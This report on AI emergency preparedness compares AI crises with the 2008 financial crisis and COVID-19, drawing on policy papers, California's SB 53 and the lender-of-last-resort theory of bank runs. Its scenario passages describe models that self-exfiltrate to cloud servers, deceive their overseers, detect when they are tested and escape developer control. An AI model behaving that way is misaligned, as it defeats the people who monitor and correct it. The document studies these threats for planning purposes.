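# Where the comparison of AI emergencies with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 breaks down

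## The two crises and the AI emergencies they are compared with

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system, or the discovery of what such a system can do, requires action faster than ordinary rule-making allows. None so far has come near the scale of a financial crash or a pandemic, so the people who plan for one draw on other kinds of emergency, often the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, uses both as case studies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and respond to threats from AI, using pandemic planning as one of its models, along with counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents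 alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

An AI emergency plan adapted from a pandemic plan keeps the same warning sign, people falling ill, and the same tools. But an AI emergency may not make anyone ill, and the tools may have nothing to act on. Whether the warning sign and tools would work depends on what happened in the two crises and on what kind of AI emergency the planner has in mind.

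### What happened in 2008 and 2020

The financial crisis was a run, mostly by professional lenders rather than ordinary bank depositors. Banks and investment firms held mortgages and other assets that would pay out over decades, and they financed them with loans that lasted days or weeks, which lenders had to keep renewing. Losses on US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) mounted in 2007, and in August lenders began to hold back because they could not tell which firms held the bad loans. Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, lost its funding in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold guarantees on mortgage securities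 to banks around the world and could not meet their demands for cash. That same day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund (a pool of short-term loans that savers treat much like a bank account), disclosed that its Lehman debt had pushed its shares below their usual value of one dollar, and investors pulled their money out of similar funds. The US Treasury announced a temporary guarantee for such funds on 19 September. On 3 October, eighteen days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Congress passed the law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Treasury soon spent much of it on shares in banks instead. Wilkinson and colleagues put the loss in global asset value at more than $2 trillion.

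The first public sign of COVID-19 came on 31 December 2019, when health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let laboratories elsewhere start developing tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert at the time. Governments' responses differed, with Sweden relying on voluntary measures, China imposing strict controls under its "zero-COVID" policy, and New Zealand keeping the virus out for a time. On 2 December 2020 the UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine anywhere based on results from a large late-stage trial, and the US followed on 11 December. Official counts exceed 7 million deaths,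 while estimates of excess deaths, those beyond what would be expected in normal years, range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in the global fatality rate to the vaccines and their high uptake.

In both crises, officials were reacting to harm that had already begun. In 2008 borrowers were defaulting and funds were collapsing, and in 2020 people were going to hospital. Officials disagreed about how bad things would get, and some acted slowly, but after the first weeks nobody could seriously deny that something had happened.

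### Three kinds of AI emergency

An AI emergency can also start with a damaging incident, in which an AI system contributes to harm that people outside the developer can observe. Wilkinson and colleagues mainly have this kind of emergency in mind, and their examples include financial markets that freeze after a cascade of AI failures and autonomous weapons that set off a deadly response. The comparison with 2008 and COVID-19 fits this kind best.

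In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Writers disagree about how much has to go wrong before the term applies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, applies it when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the stricter wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. After finding that some definitions include failures already occurring in current systems and others apply only to highly advanced ones, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research drew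 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works instead of using a definition. Two officials can therefore agree on the facts of an episode and still disagree about whether control was lost.

This report's working definition of an AI emergency does not require damage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Even if the model has hurt nobody so far, someone has to detect it, an agency has to take responsibility for the problem, and someone needs the legal power to make the cloud provider switch the machines off.

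The remaining kind of emergency, a capability discovery, has no obvious counterpart in 2008. A capability evaluation is a test, run by a developer or an outside tester, of what an AI model can do. Such a test might show that a model could guide an amateur through producing a biological weapon, or break out of the software that confines it. Nobody would have been harmed, and the only evidence would be the test result.

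Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario of this type in detail. A company's earlier models have already sped up its AI research two- to threefold, and preliminary estimates suggest a tenfold speed-up from its new one. Evaluations show that the new model is close to being able to reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. It can recognise when they are testing it, which casts doubt on the next round of tests, and it can find serious new vulnerabilities in the software that contains it. The model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators do not think they could tell if it were lying. The company is unsure whether its safeguards are good enough but uses the model internally anyway, because it expects a less careful competitor to build something similar and overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to contact in government. Nobody has been harmed at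 this point, but the scenario ends in a loss of control, so one kind of emergency can turn into another.

A worrying test result from an AI model is an emergency, in the sense used here, only if the time for easy action may be short. A thief may copy the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour), a rival may be a few months behind, or the developer may already be relying on the model in its own research. If none of these applies, and a single company holds the model and can leave it unreleased, the result is still worrying but there is time to write ordinary rules.

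The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has terms that fit this distinction. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or damage to property. In an "AI hazard", the harm is only potential. A "serious AI hazard", in the wording that the trade body techUK reproduces, could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A capability discovery belongs in this last category, which does not specify how fast anyone has to act.

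### Definitions that begin with harm

Several laws and scholarly works set a narrower threshold, at deaths or roughly a billion dollars of damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, uses the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's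 briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A dangerous capability can certainly create a catastrophic risk in this sense, since the definition concerns what may happen. The gap opens at the point where California requires a prompt report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

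- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can count as a critical safety incident without injury or damage, and the statute excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer that learns from a test that its model can help build a weapon therefore has no critical safety incident to report. Neither does a developer whose model escaped its control but hurt nobody, unless the model deceived the developer in the process.

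Test results do reach people outside the company, but more slowly. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new model or before. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, where the company never releases the model, the internal-use summary would be the main channel, and a result obtained the day after one summary could wait three months for the next. This delay fits poorly with one purpose of incident reporting given in the legislature's findings, which is to let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

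Zhang and colleagues define "emergency" similarly, as something like the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI that evades control and gathers resources, on a scale of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They place capability tests earlier, in the first two of the four phases of China's emergency system. Those two are prevention and preparedness, then monitoring and early warning, and they are followed by response and recovery. Developers would commit in advance to particular safeguards at particular capability thresholds, so that a worrying test result triggers a measure already chosen. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

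The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but part of it is substantive. The scheme works for capabilities that somebody foresaw and wrote a threshold for. Mengesha and colleagues stress that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that AI systems fail in unpredictable ways. An unforeseen capability would have no measure prepared for it, and it would not yet be an emergency either.

There are still decent reasons to begin with harm. A court or ministry can count deaths and dollars, whereas test results are open to dispute, and models may behave differently under test than in use, as Somani and colleagues warn. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action altogether. However, Somani and colleagues note that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone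 detects the danger. In such a case, a definition that waits for harm, though easier to apply, would apply too late to be of much use.

By contrast, the procedure in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does not always require confirmed harm. It sorts incidents into three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights and loss of developer control all lead straight to escalation, even if no one has confirmed harm, and a separate check for near misses can lead to an alert. The first step is still to determine whether AI was a causal factor in an incident, and a laboratory result alone may not count as an incident.

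### When a lesson carries over

Planners draw on past crises because a new kind of emergency has no record and leaves little time to devise a response from scratch once it starts. A lesson applies only if the mechanism that made the old response work is also present in the new case.

British pandemic planning shows how easily preparations for one emergency can fail in another. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Looking for ill people therefore missed many who were infectious. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective, which is probably too strong, since slow decisions and low public trust also hurt many governments in 2020. Still, a method that depended on symptoms did not carry over from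 influenza to COVID-19, though the two respiratory viruses have far more in common with each other than either has with a computer program.

A difference between two cases that may stop a lesson from one applying to the other is a disanalogy. Six of them could separate AI emergencies from the crises of 2008 and 2020:

- Officials may have to act before there are any visible losses.
- Private companies hold most of the information that would reveal the danger.
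- No lender of last resort, a public body that lends to sound institutions when nobody else will, stands ready.
- No vaccine, or anything that protects whole populations as a vaccine does, is on the way.
- The harm may be irreversible.
- An opponent, whether a person or an AI system, may adapt to each defence.

The differences from the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 do not apply equally to every AI emergency. A damaging incident has visible losses by definition, and a hospital system that goes down after an AI-assisted cyberattack can usually be restored. Adaptive opponents matter a great deal in such an attack but hardly at all when a badly specified trading program fails by accident. A capability discovered in testing has caused no losses, so the people who ran the test may be the only ones who know there is anything to respond to.

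## Historical comparisons: what analysts have drawn from the two crises

### COVID-19 as a model of gradual AI progress

Comparisons between COVID-19 and AI go back to the first months of the pandemic, when AI safety researchers were debating whether the most capable systems would arrive in a sudden jump or through a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years. One definition of slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one year. Slow takeoff seemed advantageous because institutions could learn from the failures of weaker systems, warning signs would appear in time to act on them, and people would have time to agree that the problem was serious.

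In 2020 some of these researchers pointed out that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and wasted them. SARS and other epidemics had given health officials experience, but the lessons applied poorly to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Agreement also came late, and commentators were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu in March 2020. If governments failed to take cheap precautions against a danger everybody understood, they would probably do worse with one that is harder to picture. On this argument, slow takeoff would not be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improved first.

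Sceptics argued that AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, differs from COVID-19 in three ways. First, the pandemic brought problems that no recent epidemic had posed, such as worldwide equipment shortages, whereas the causes of misalignment would probably stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Second, most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a problem with years of lead time. Third, developers can prevent a dangerous AI system from being deployed, but nobody can stop new viruses from arising. On this view, the fair comparison would be with what governments did to prevent pandemics before COVID-19 appeared.

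Defenders of the comparison answered the point about novelty by listing failures on problems that officials had understood for years. The US Food and Drug Administration had held back the expansion of testing, hospitals had been slow to start reusing masks that were clearly going to run out, and governments had waited weeks to order lockdowns when simple arithmetic showed that the delay would do harm. The sceptics conceded that novelty therefore could not explain the poor response, but they kept their other two points. On prevention, the defenders answered that less contact with wild animals and stricter laboratory safety would make pandemics rarer. The sceptics agreed, but doubted that anyone could eliminate pandemics.

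The argument about time depends heavily on the kind of emergency. Two months is short if a government has several years to decide. After a capability discovery, though, it could use up most of the period in which action is easy, so the record of early 2020 is more worrying there than for the gradual progress that both sides had in mind. Governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. Practice seems to help with a threat that resembles the last one, but this offers little reassurance about a first AI emergency.

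### Four conditions drawn from three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues instead ask when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. They used desk research and expert interviews to study three cases, chosen for their differences in global impact and government response: the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service.

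In their account, the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at the same time:

- Symmetric harm: all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit together, so each had a reason to cooperate.
- Existing institutions: central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies were already there to be given more power.
- Shared understanding of causes: officials knew how financial contagion worked and had a common vocabulary for it.
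- Concentrated authority: emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

COVID-19 was large and urgent enough that countries should have cooperated, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that other conditions for cooperation were missing. The WHO could not enforce its rules, governments blamed one another over the origin of the virus, and countries competed for vaccines. Their assessment of WannaCry is mixed. Within the UK, the new National Cyber Security Centre had the technical authority to coordinate the response, officials and companies shared information informally, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. The crisis was also technically easy to contain, since victims had failed to install an existing patch and an independent researcher stopped the spread the same day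 by buying a domain name.

"Success" here means that durable governance followed. After 2008 that included the Dodd-Frank Act in the US, the Basel III rules on bank capital and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. One of the new rules closely resembles a capability threshold for AI. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and any bank that scores above a set level automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. By the same measure the response to COVID-19 failed, although vaccines cut the death rate. An official responsible for limiting deaths or losses during an emergency would want a different measure and might rank the three cases differently. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the success of the 2008 response remains disputed, and they do not present their cases as a comprehensive audit of crises.

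### The four conditions in an AI emergency

Some AI emergencies would harm countries about equally, while others would harm some countries far more than others. If a failure at a few large AI providers stopped banks and hospitals in every country that used them, governments would have the same incentive to cooperate as in 2008. But when a new capability is discovered, no one has been harmed yet, and the country where it happens may see the capability as an advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues describe both the US and China as pursuing AI for a strategic lead that rivals could not match. Unlike a bank run, a model that can find serious flaws in other countries' software may be an asset to the government that has access to it, even though it endangers those countries.

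Several governments already have AI safety or security institutes that test models, collaborate with one another on methods and have agreements with developers for access. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal roles in a crisis, following the pattern of 2008. The institutes' budgets are modest, though. The UK committed £100 million over two years when it announced its institute in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues put at less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The WHO's experience is also a warning, because it was an established institution with an emergency procedure and still could not make governments follow its advice. An AI emergency that began in finance would at least fall to central banks and the Financial Stability Board, which already have arrangements for coordinating in a crisis.

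A shared understanding of causes would be hardest to reach. Private companies own most of the evaluations of how models behave, and only a few public institutes can check them. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do, and security reasons to keep vulnerabilities quiet. Even with full access, investigators would be relying on a science of explaining model behavior that is still developing. If an AI system damaged a power grid, they might have to establish whether someone directed it, it malfunctioned, or it pursued a goal that nobody gave it, and each would call for a different response. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A dispute over the origin of an AI incident could therefore last as long as the one over the origin of COVID-19.

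Authority is already concentrated in one respect, since a developer can switch off a model that has not been released or stolen. No central bank could switch off a failing mortgage market. But the developer makes that decision alone and bears the cost, and it has less power over the model once it runs on other people's computers. Governments often lack the legal authority even to demand information from developers.

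A sudden AI failure in finance or another regulated sector could meet most of these conditions. A capability discovery meets almost none of them internationally. Domestically it may meet one, concentrated authority, but a company holds that authority. Wilkinson and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that a capability discovery would be a poor starting point for new international rules, even if it were the more dangerous event.

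### Preparing without a first disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues believe that binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis, so they advise governments to prepare draft agreements and communication channels in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, does not want to rely on a crisis. The safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, concentrate on preventing harm by specifying which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs. They include much less about what developers, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha expects that in a crisis those groups would either be having the critical conversations for the first time or acting without knowing how the others reason.

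Mengesha also draws lessons from earlier regimes, but different ones. Nuclear regulators use a standard scale to classify events, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. The International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on disease outbreaks, require states to report certain signals within a time limit, even while the facts are uncertain. In critical infrastructure, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators in each sector. All three regimes assign responsibility before an event and assume that prevention will sometimes fail.

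A similar regime is harder to build for AI, partly because the categories of emergency are blurred. A cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory belongs to two fields at once, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but does nothing further fits no existing category well. The older regimes also had decades to build trust and compatible procedures, while AI governance needs both before the kind of event that usually prompts governments to create them.

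The remaining difference is how far regulators can learn by doing. In older fields, they investigated each accident and changed the rules, so the next accident did less damage. This works only if society can withstand each accident and has time to change the rules before the next one. Mengesha argues that as the potential severity of AI accidents rises and the time to respond shrinks, learning this way becomes undesirable or infeasible. The argument is persuasive for the worst cases but weaker for near misses and small incidents. Those do little harm, and regulators can still learn a good deal from them if somebody outside the company hears of them.

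Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios and each developer, cloud provider and agency would file its planned response to each, including what would trigger it and what resources it would use. Companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. Mengesha bases the proposal partly on experiments modelled on climate negotiations. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate. Mengesha infers that actors who can see one another's planned responses will be readier to act. Laboratory games are weak evidence of how rival companies and states would behave, and Mengesha accepts that firms might file plans they do not intend to carry out.

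The main nuclear conventions on notification and assistance followed Chernobyl, and the present International Health Regulations followed SARS. These regimes are examples of working arrangements, but governments built them after disasters. Wilkinson and colleagues do give an example where preparing early helped. Negotiators had a draft agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. But that was a slow environmental problem with no emergency to set the timetable, so it supports having a draft ready and little else.

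### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI is better compared with electricity and the internet than with emergencies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a new capability affects the world only after companies have built products around it and people have changed how they work, which has usually taken decades. Electric generators spread through American industry for nearly forty years before productivity figures showed the gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay to give institutions time to adapt to AI. They also think a system that misread instructions dangerously would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

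They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over drastic controls on who may have powerful models. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

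Their historical evidence comes from earlier technologies that frightened governments. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted guaranteed access to private communications. It eventually gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When computer worms began to spread, engineers responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find software vulnerabilities faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them effectively.

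Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not need to wait for a technology to be widely adopted. A criminal with a capable model can use it the same day. They also expect that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attack and defence, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. A developer that uses a new model for its own research, as in the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, can also move quickly because it does not have to persuade customers or rebuild a factory. The argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore stronger for jobs and growth than for the emergencies that planners worry about most.

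*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still allows that their policy conclusions may be right, because strengthening defences is more urgent if a technology is dangerous.

The papers differ less on policy than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can gain only a few months, and they conclude that the money should go into defence. But a few months in which only one company has a dangerous capability can fairly be called an emergency, because someone has to decide quickly whom to warn and which systems to repair first. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of harmful events, and they accept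 that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to emergency powers over developers much more than to emergency planning. Whether they are right depends largely on how much defenders can do in those months, which may be a lot for software and rather less for biology.

### How the choice of comparison steers policy

Comparing AI to electricity suggests different policies than comparing it to a pandemic, even before anyone has looked at the evidence on AI. *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 such comparisons and the concerns each raises for policymakers. Comparing AI to electricity raises the questions of how widely people can use it and who gains, while comparing it to nuclear weapons raises the questions of which states are racing to develop it and how to stop it spreading. Calling AI a "black box" draws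 attention to accountability, and calling it a "tool" draws attention to ordinary engineering reliability.

Maas traces how such comparisons have shaped policy. The US military described computer networks as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command and gave the armed forces a larger role in cybersecurity. In the debate about whether to publish AI models that criminals could misuse, one side drew on open science and the other on software security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders because they can patch it. Maas points out that both comparisons may mislead, since AI may exploit weaknesses in people and institutions that are much harder to fix.

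The effect of a metaphor has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures resembling public health. Most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority. Officials who have had weeks of briefings may be less suggestible than participants reading a short text.

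None of the 55 entries is a pandemic or a financial crisis, because the survey collects comparisons for AI itself, not for AI emergencies. Comparisons for AI emergencies probably steer planners in the same way. The 2008 comparison draws attention to connections between firms and to which public body can step in with money. The COVID-19 comparison draws attention to detecting cases, slowing the spread and finding a cure. Maas suggests asking what a metaphor leaves out, and both of these leave out a dangerous capability that exists only on one company's computers.

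### What a few crises can show

The four conditions of Wilkinson and colleagues rest on one case that met all of them, one that largely failed them and one in between. Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered, or whether something else did. In 2008 the losses threatened governments and wealthy investors as well as ordinary people, and that alone might explain the speed of the response. WannaCry also fits the conditions loosely. The success of the British response is credited to trusted technical expertise and a limited scope that allowed informal coordination, while symmetric harm and emergency power played little part.

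All three cases also became crises. An analyst who studies only disasters cannot tell the mistakes that cause them from the mistakes that officials make all the time without much consequence. To learn which preparations work, the analyst also needs cases in which the danger passed, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak, which health authorities contained, or the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which its creditors rescued in 1998 at a meeting that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged.

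Hindsight especially affects the third condition, because it is easy to judge in retrospect that people understood the crisis they handled well and were confused about the other. Wilkinson and colleagues say the mechanisms of financial contagion in 2008 were well understood, which allowed a rapid diagnosis, but few people thought so at the time. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The US Treasury's switch from buying bad assets to buying shares in banks also suggests a change of diagnosis. Congress appointed a commission to find the causes, and only six of its ten members endorsed the findings it reported in January 2011. By contrast, scientists had the complete genome of the COVID-19 virus less than two weeks after the first public report, although they argued for much longer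 about how it travelled through the air.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, or set of similar past events from which to estimate a probability. They direct this at numerical forecasts of catastrophe, but it also weakens comparisons with 2008 and COVID-19, as well as their own comparison with electricity. They defend their comparison by saying that past patterns should be the default until specific evidence shows that AI breaks them. That is reasonable for technology adoption, which has happened many times, but emergencies caused by a previously unused capability have been far rarer.

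A few other precedents might teach planners more than another study of 2008. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Nobody had fallen ill, and the danger came entirely from a research result. In January 2012 scientists in the field announced a voluntary 60-day pause in that work, which lasted about a year while governments reviewed their rules. The comparison with AI has an obvious weakness, because a few dozen scientists, many of them on public grants, could agree to stop far more easily than companies competing for customers and investors.

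## What a lender of last resort does, and whether AI could have one

The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG the day after Lehman failed because lending in a panic has long been part of a central bank's job, and economists have a clear theory of why it works. The same theory explains why a loan would do nothing in many AI emergencies but could help in a few.

### A bank run in numbers

Banks lend money for years at a time but let depositors withdraw at any moment. In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of the bank runs this can cause, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model using small numbers.

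Suppose a hundred people have $1 each and can buy an asset that is worth $1 if they sell it early and $2 if they hold it to the end. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who, and nobody can check afterwards whether someone who claimed to need it really did. People who invest alone get $1 if they need their money early and $2 if they don't. A bank can pool the money, buy the same asset, and offer $1.28 to people who withdraw early and about $1.81 to people who wait. The average payout is slightly lower than for people who invest alone, $1.68 against $1.75, but cautious people prefer the bank because they get more if they need their money early.

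If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 units of the asset to pay them $32 in total. The remaining 68 units grow to $136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors about $1.81, so none of them has a reason to withdraw early for $1.28.

But each of them has to guess what the others will do. An early withdrawal takes $1.28 out of a pool that holds only $1 per person, so less remains for those who wait:

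| People who withdraw early | Cost to the bank | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 78 | $99.84 | $0.01 |
| 79 | $101.12 | nothing |

A depositor who expects more than 56.25% of the 100 depositors to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. If everyone expects this, the bank collapses, even though it made no bad investment and the asset would still have paid $2 to anyone who held it. Diamond adds that a run needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and knows the others have seen, such as a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even depositors who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to believe it.

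Diamond mentions central-bank lending only briefly, but his numbers can illustrate how it would work. Suppose all 75 patient depositors try to withdraw along with the 25 who need cash. The bank sells 32 units to pay the 25, as before. It pledges the other 68 units to the central bank as collateral (property that a lender keeps if the borrower does not repay) for a loan of $96, enough to pay the 75. The 68 units later pay $136, so the bank can repay the loan with up to about 40% interest. A patient depositor who understands this knows that the bank will never have to sell those units at the low price, and that at least $1.81 will be there for them at the end, however many people withdraw now. They therefore have no reason to run, and the central bank will probably never have to make the loan.

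Banks once stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. In the example, a bank that pays only the first 25 people is safe. In practice, nobody knows how many people really need cash, and a suspension turns some of them away. Deposit insurance avoids this, and a government can offer it without holding a large reserve because it can raise taxes. Diamond notes that a private insurer might fail in the run.

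### Bagehot's rule and moral hazard

The bank in the example is solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes, but it has a liquidity problem, meaning it lacks the cash to pay what is due today. A real lender has to find out whether a bank's problem is liquidity or solvency, usually in a hurry.

*Lender of Last Resort* (1989), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, sets out the rules for such lenders that the British writers Henry Thornton and Walter Bagehot developed in the nineteenth century. Under these rules, the central bank protects the money supply as a whole, not any particular bank. It lends only to sound banks that are short of cash and lets insolvent ones fail. It charges a penalty rate, requires good collateral and announces these conditions before any crisis. The economist Perry Mehrling summarizes Bagehot's rule as lending generously in a crisis, at a high rate,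 against any security that would be good in normal times.

The words "in normal times" matter because the asset in Diamond's example sells for only $1 during the run. A central bank that valued the 68 units at that price would lend at most $68, the bank would still be unable to pay everyone, and the run would go on. The lender has to judge that the asset is worth $2 even though it is selling for $1.

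The usual objection to a lender of last resort is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Thomson Hankey of the Bank of England raised an early version of this objection against Bagehot. According to Mises Wire, whose publisher is hostile to central banking, Hankey held that good bankers did not need such help and bad ones did not deserve it. Deposit insurance has the same weakness. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business explains that a bank whose depositors feel safe can make riskier loans without fear of a run.

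History gives the objection only partial support. In *Bagehot for beginners*, Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found that the Bank of England reduced its exposure to defaults while expanding its emergency lending after 1847. So a careful lender can limit the damage. But the rule does not cover every crisis. In *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort*, Calomiris (2016) rejects the claim that proper emergency lending never subsidises default risk. Jeremiah Harman, a director of the Bank of England, said that in the panic of 1825 it had lent "by every possible means" consistent with its own safety. According to Financial History (2019), Bagehot never recommended anything so extreme.

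### What lending needs in order to work

Four features of a bank run make emergency lending effective:

- The panic feeds itself. Depositors bring about the collapse by expecting it, so a promise that changes what they expect removes the cause.
- The lender can create the scarce thing without limit. A central bank issues the money that depositors want, so nobody has to hurry to get a share.
- Somebody can value the collateral, at least roughly, while the panic is going on.
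- The loss is reversible. A bank that gets cash in time still owns its assets, and the depositors are as well off as before.

A capability discovery lacks the first feature. A model that could guide an amateur to a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether or not anyone is worried about it, so reassuring people does not reduce the danger. Damaging incidents are more varied, and people have proposed or already set up several arrangements that might fill the lender's role in them.

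A lender of last resort for AI could supply spare computing power. If a large cloud provider failed, its customers would rush to reserve capacity elsewhere, and some would reserve more than they needed for fear that others would get there first. This panic would be self-reinforcing, and much of the damage from an outage is reversible. A government could keep data-centre capacity in reserve and release it. But the reserve would have a fixed size, and once customers doubted that it was large enough, they would have the same reason to claim early as the depositors in Diamond's example. Officials would also have to decide whether a hospital or a payments company came first, without collateral or prices to help them rank the claims.

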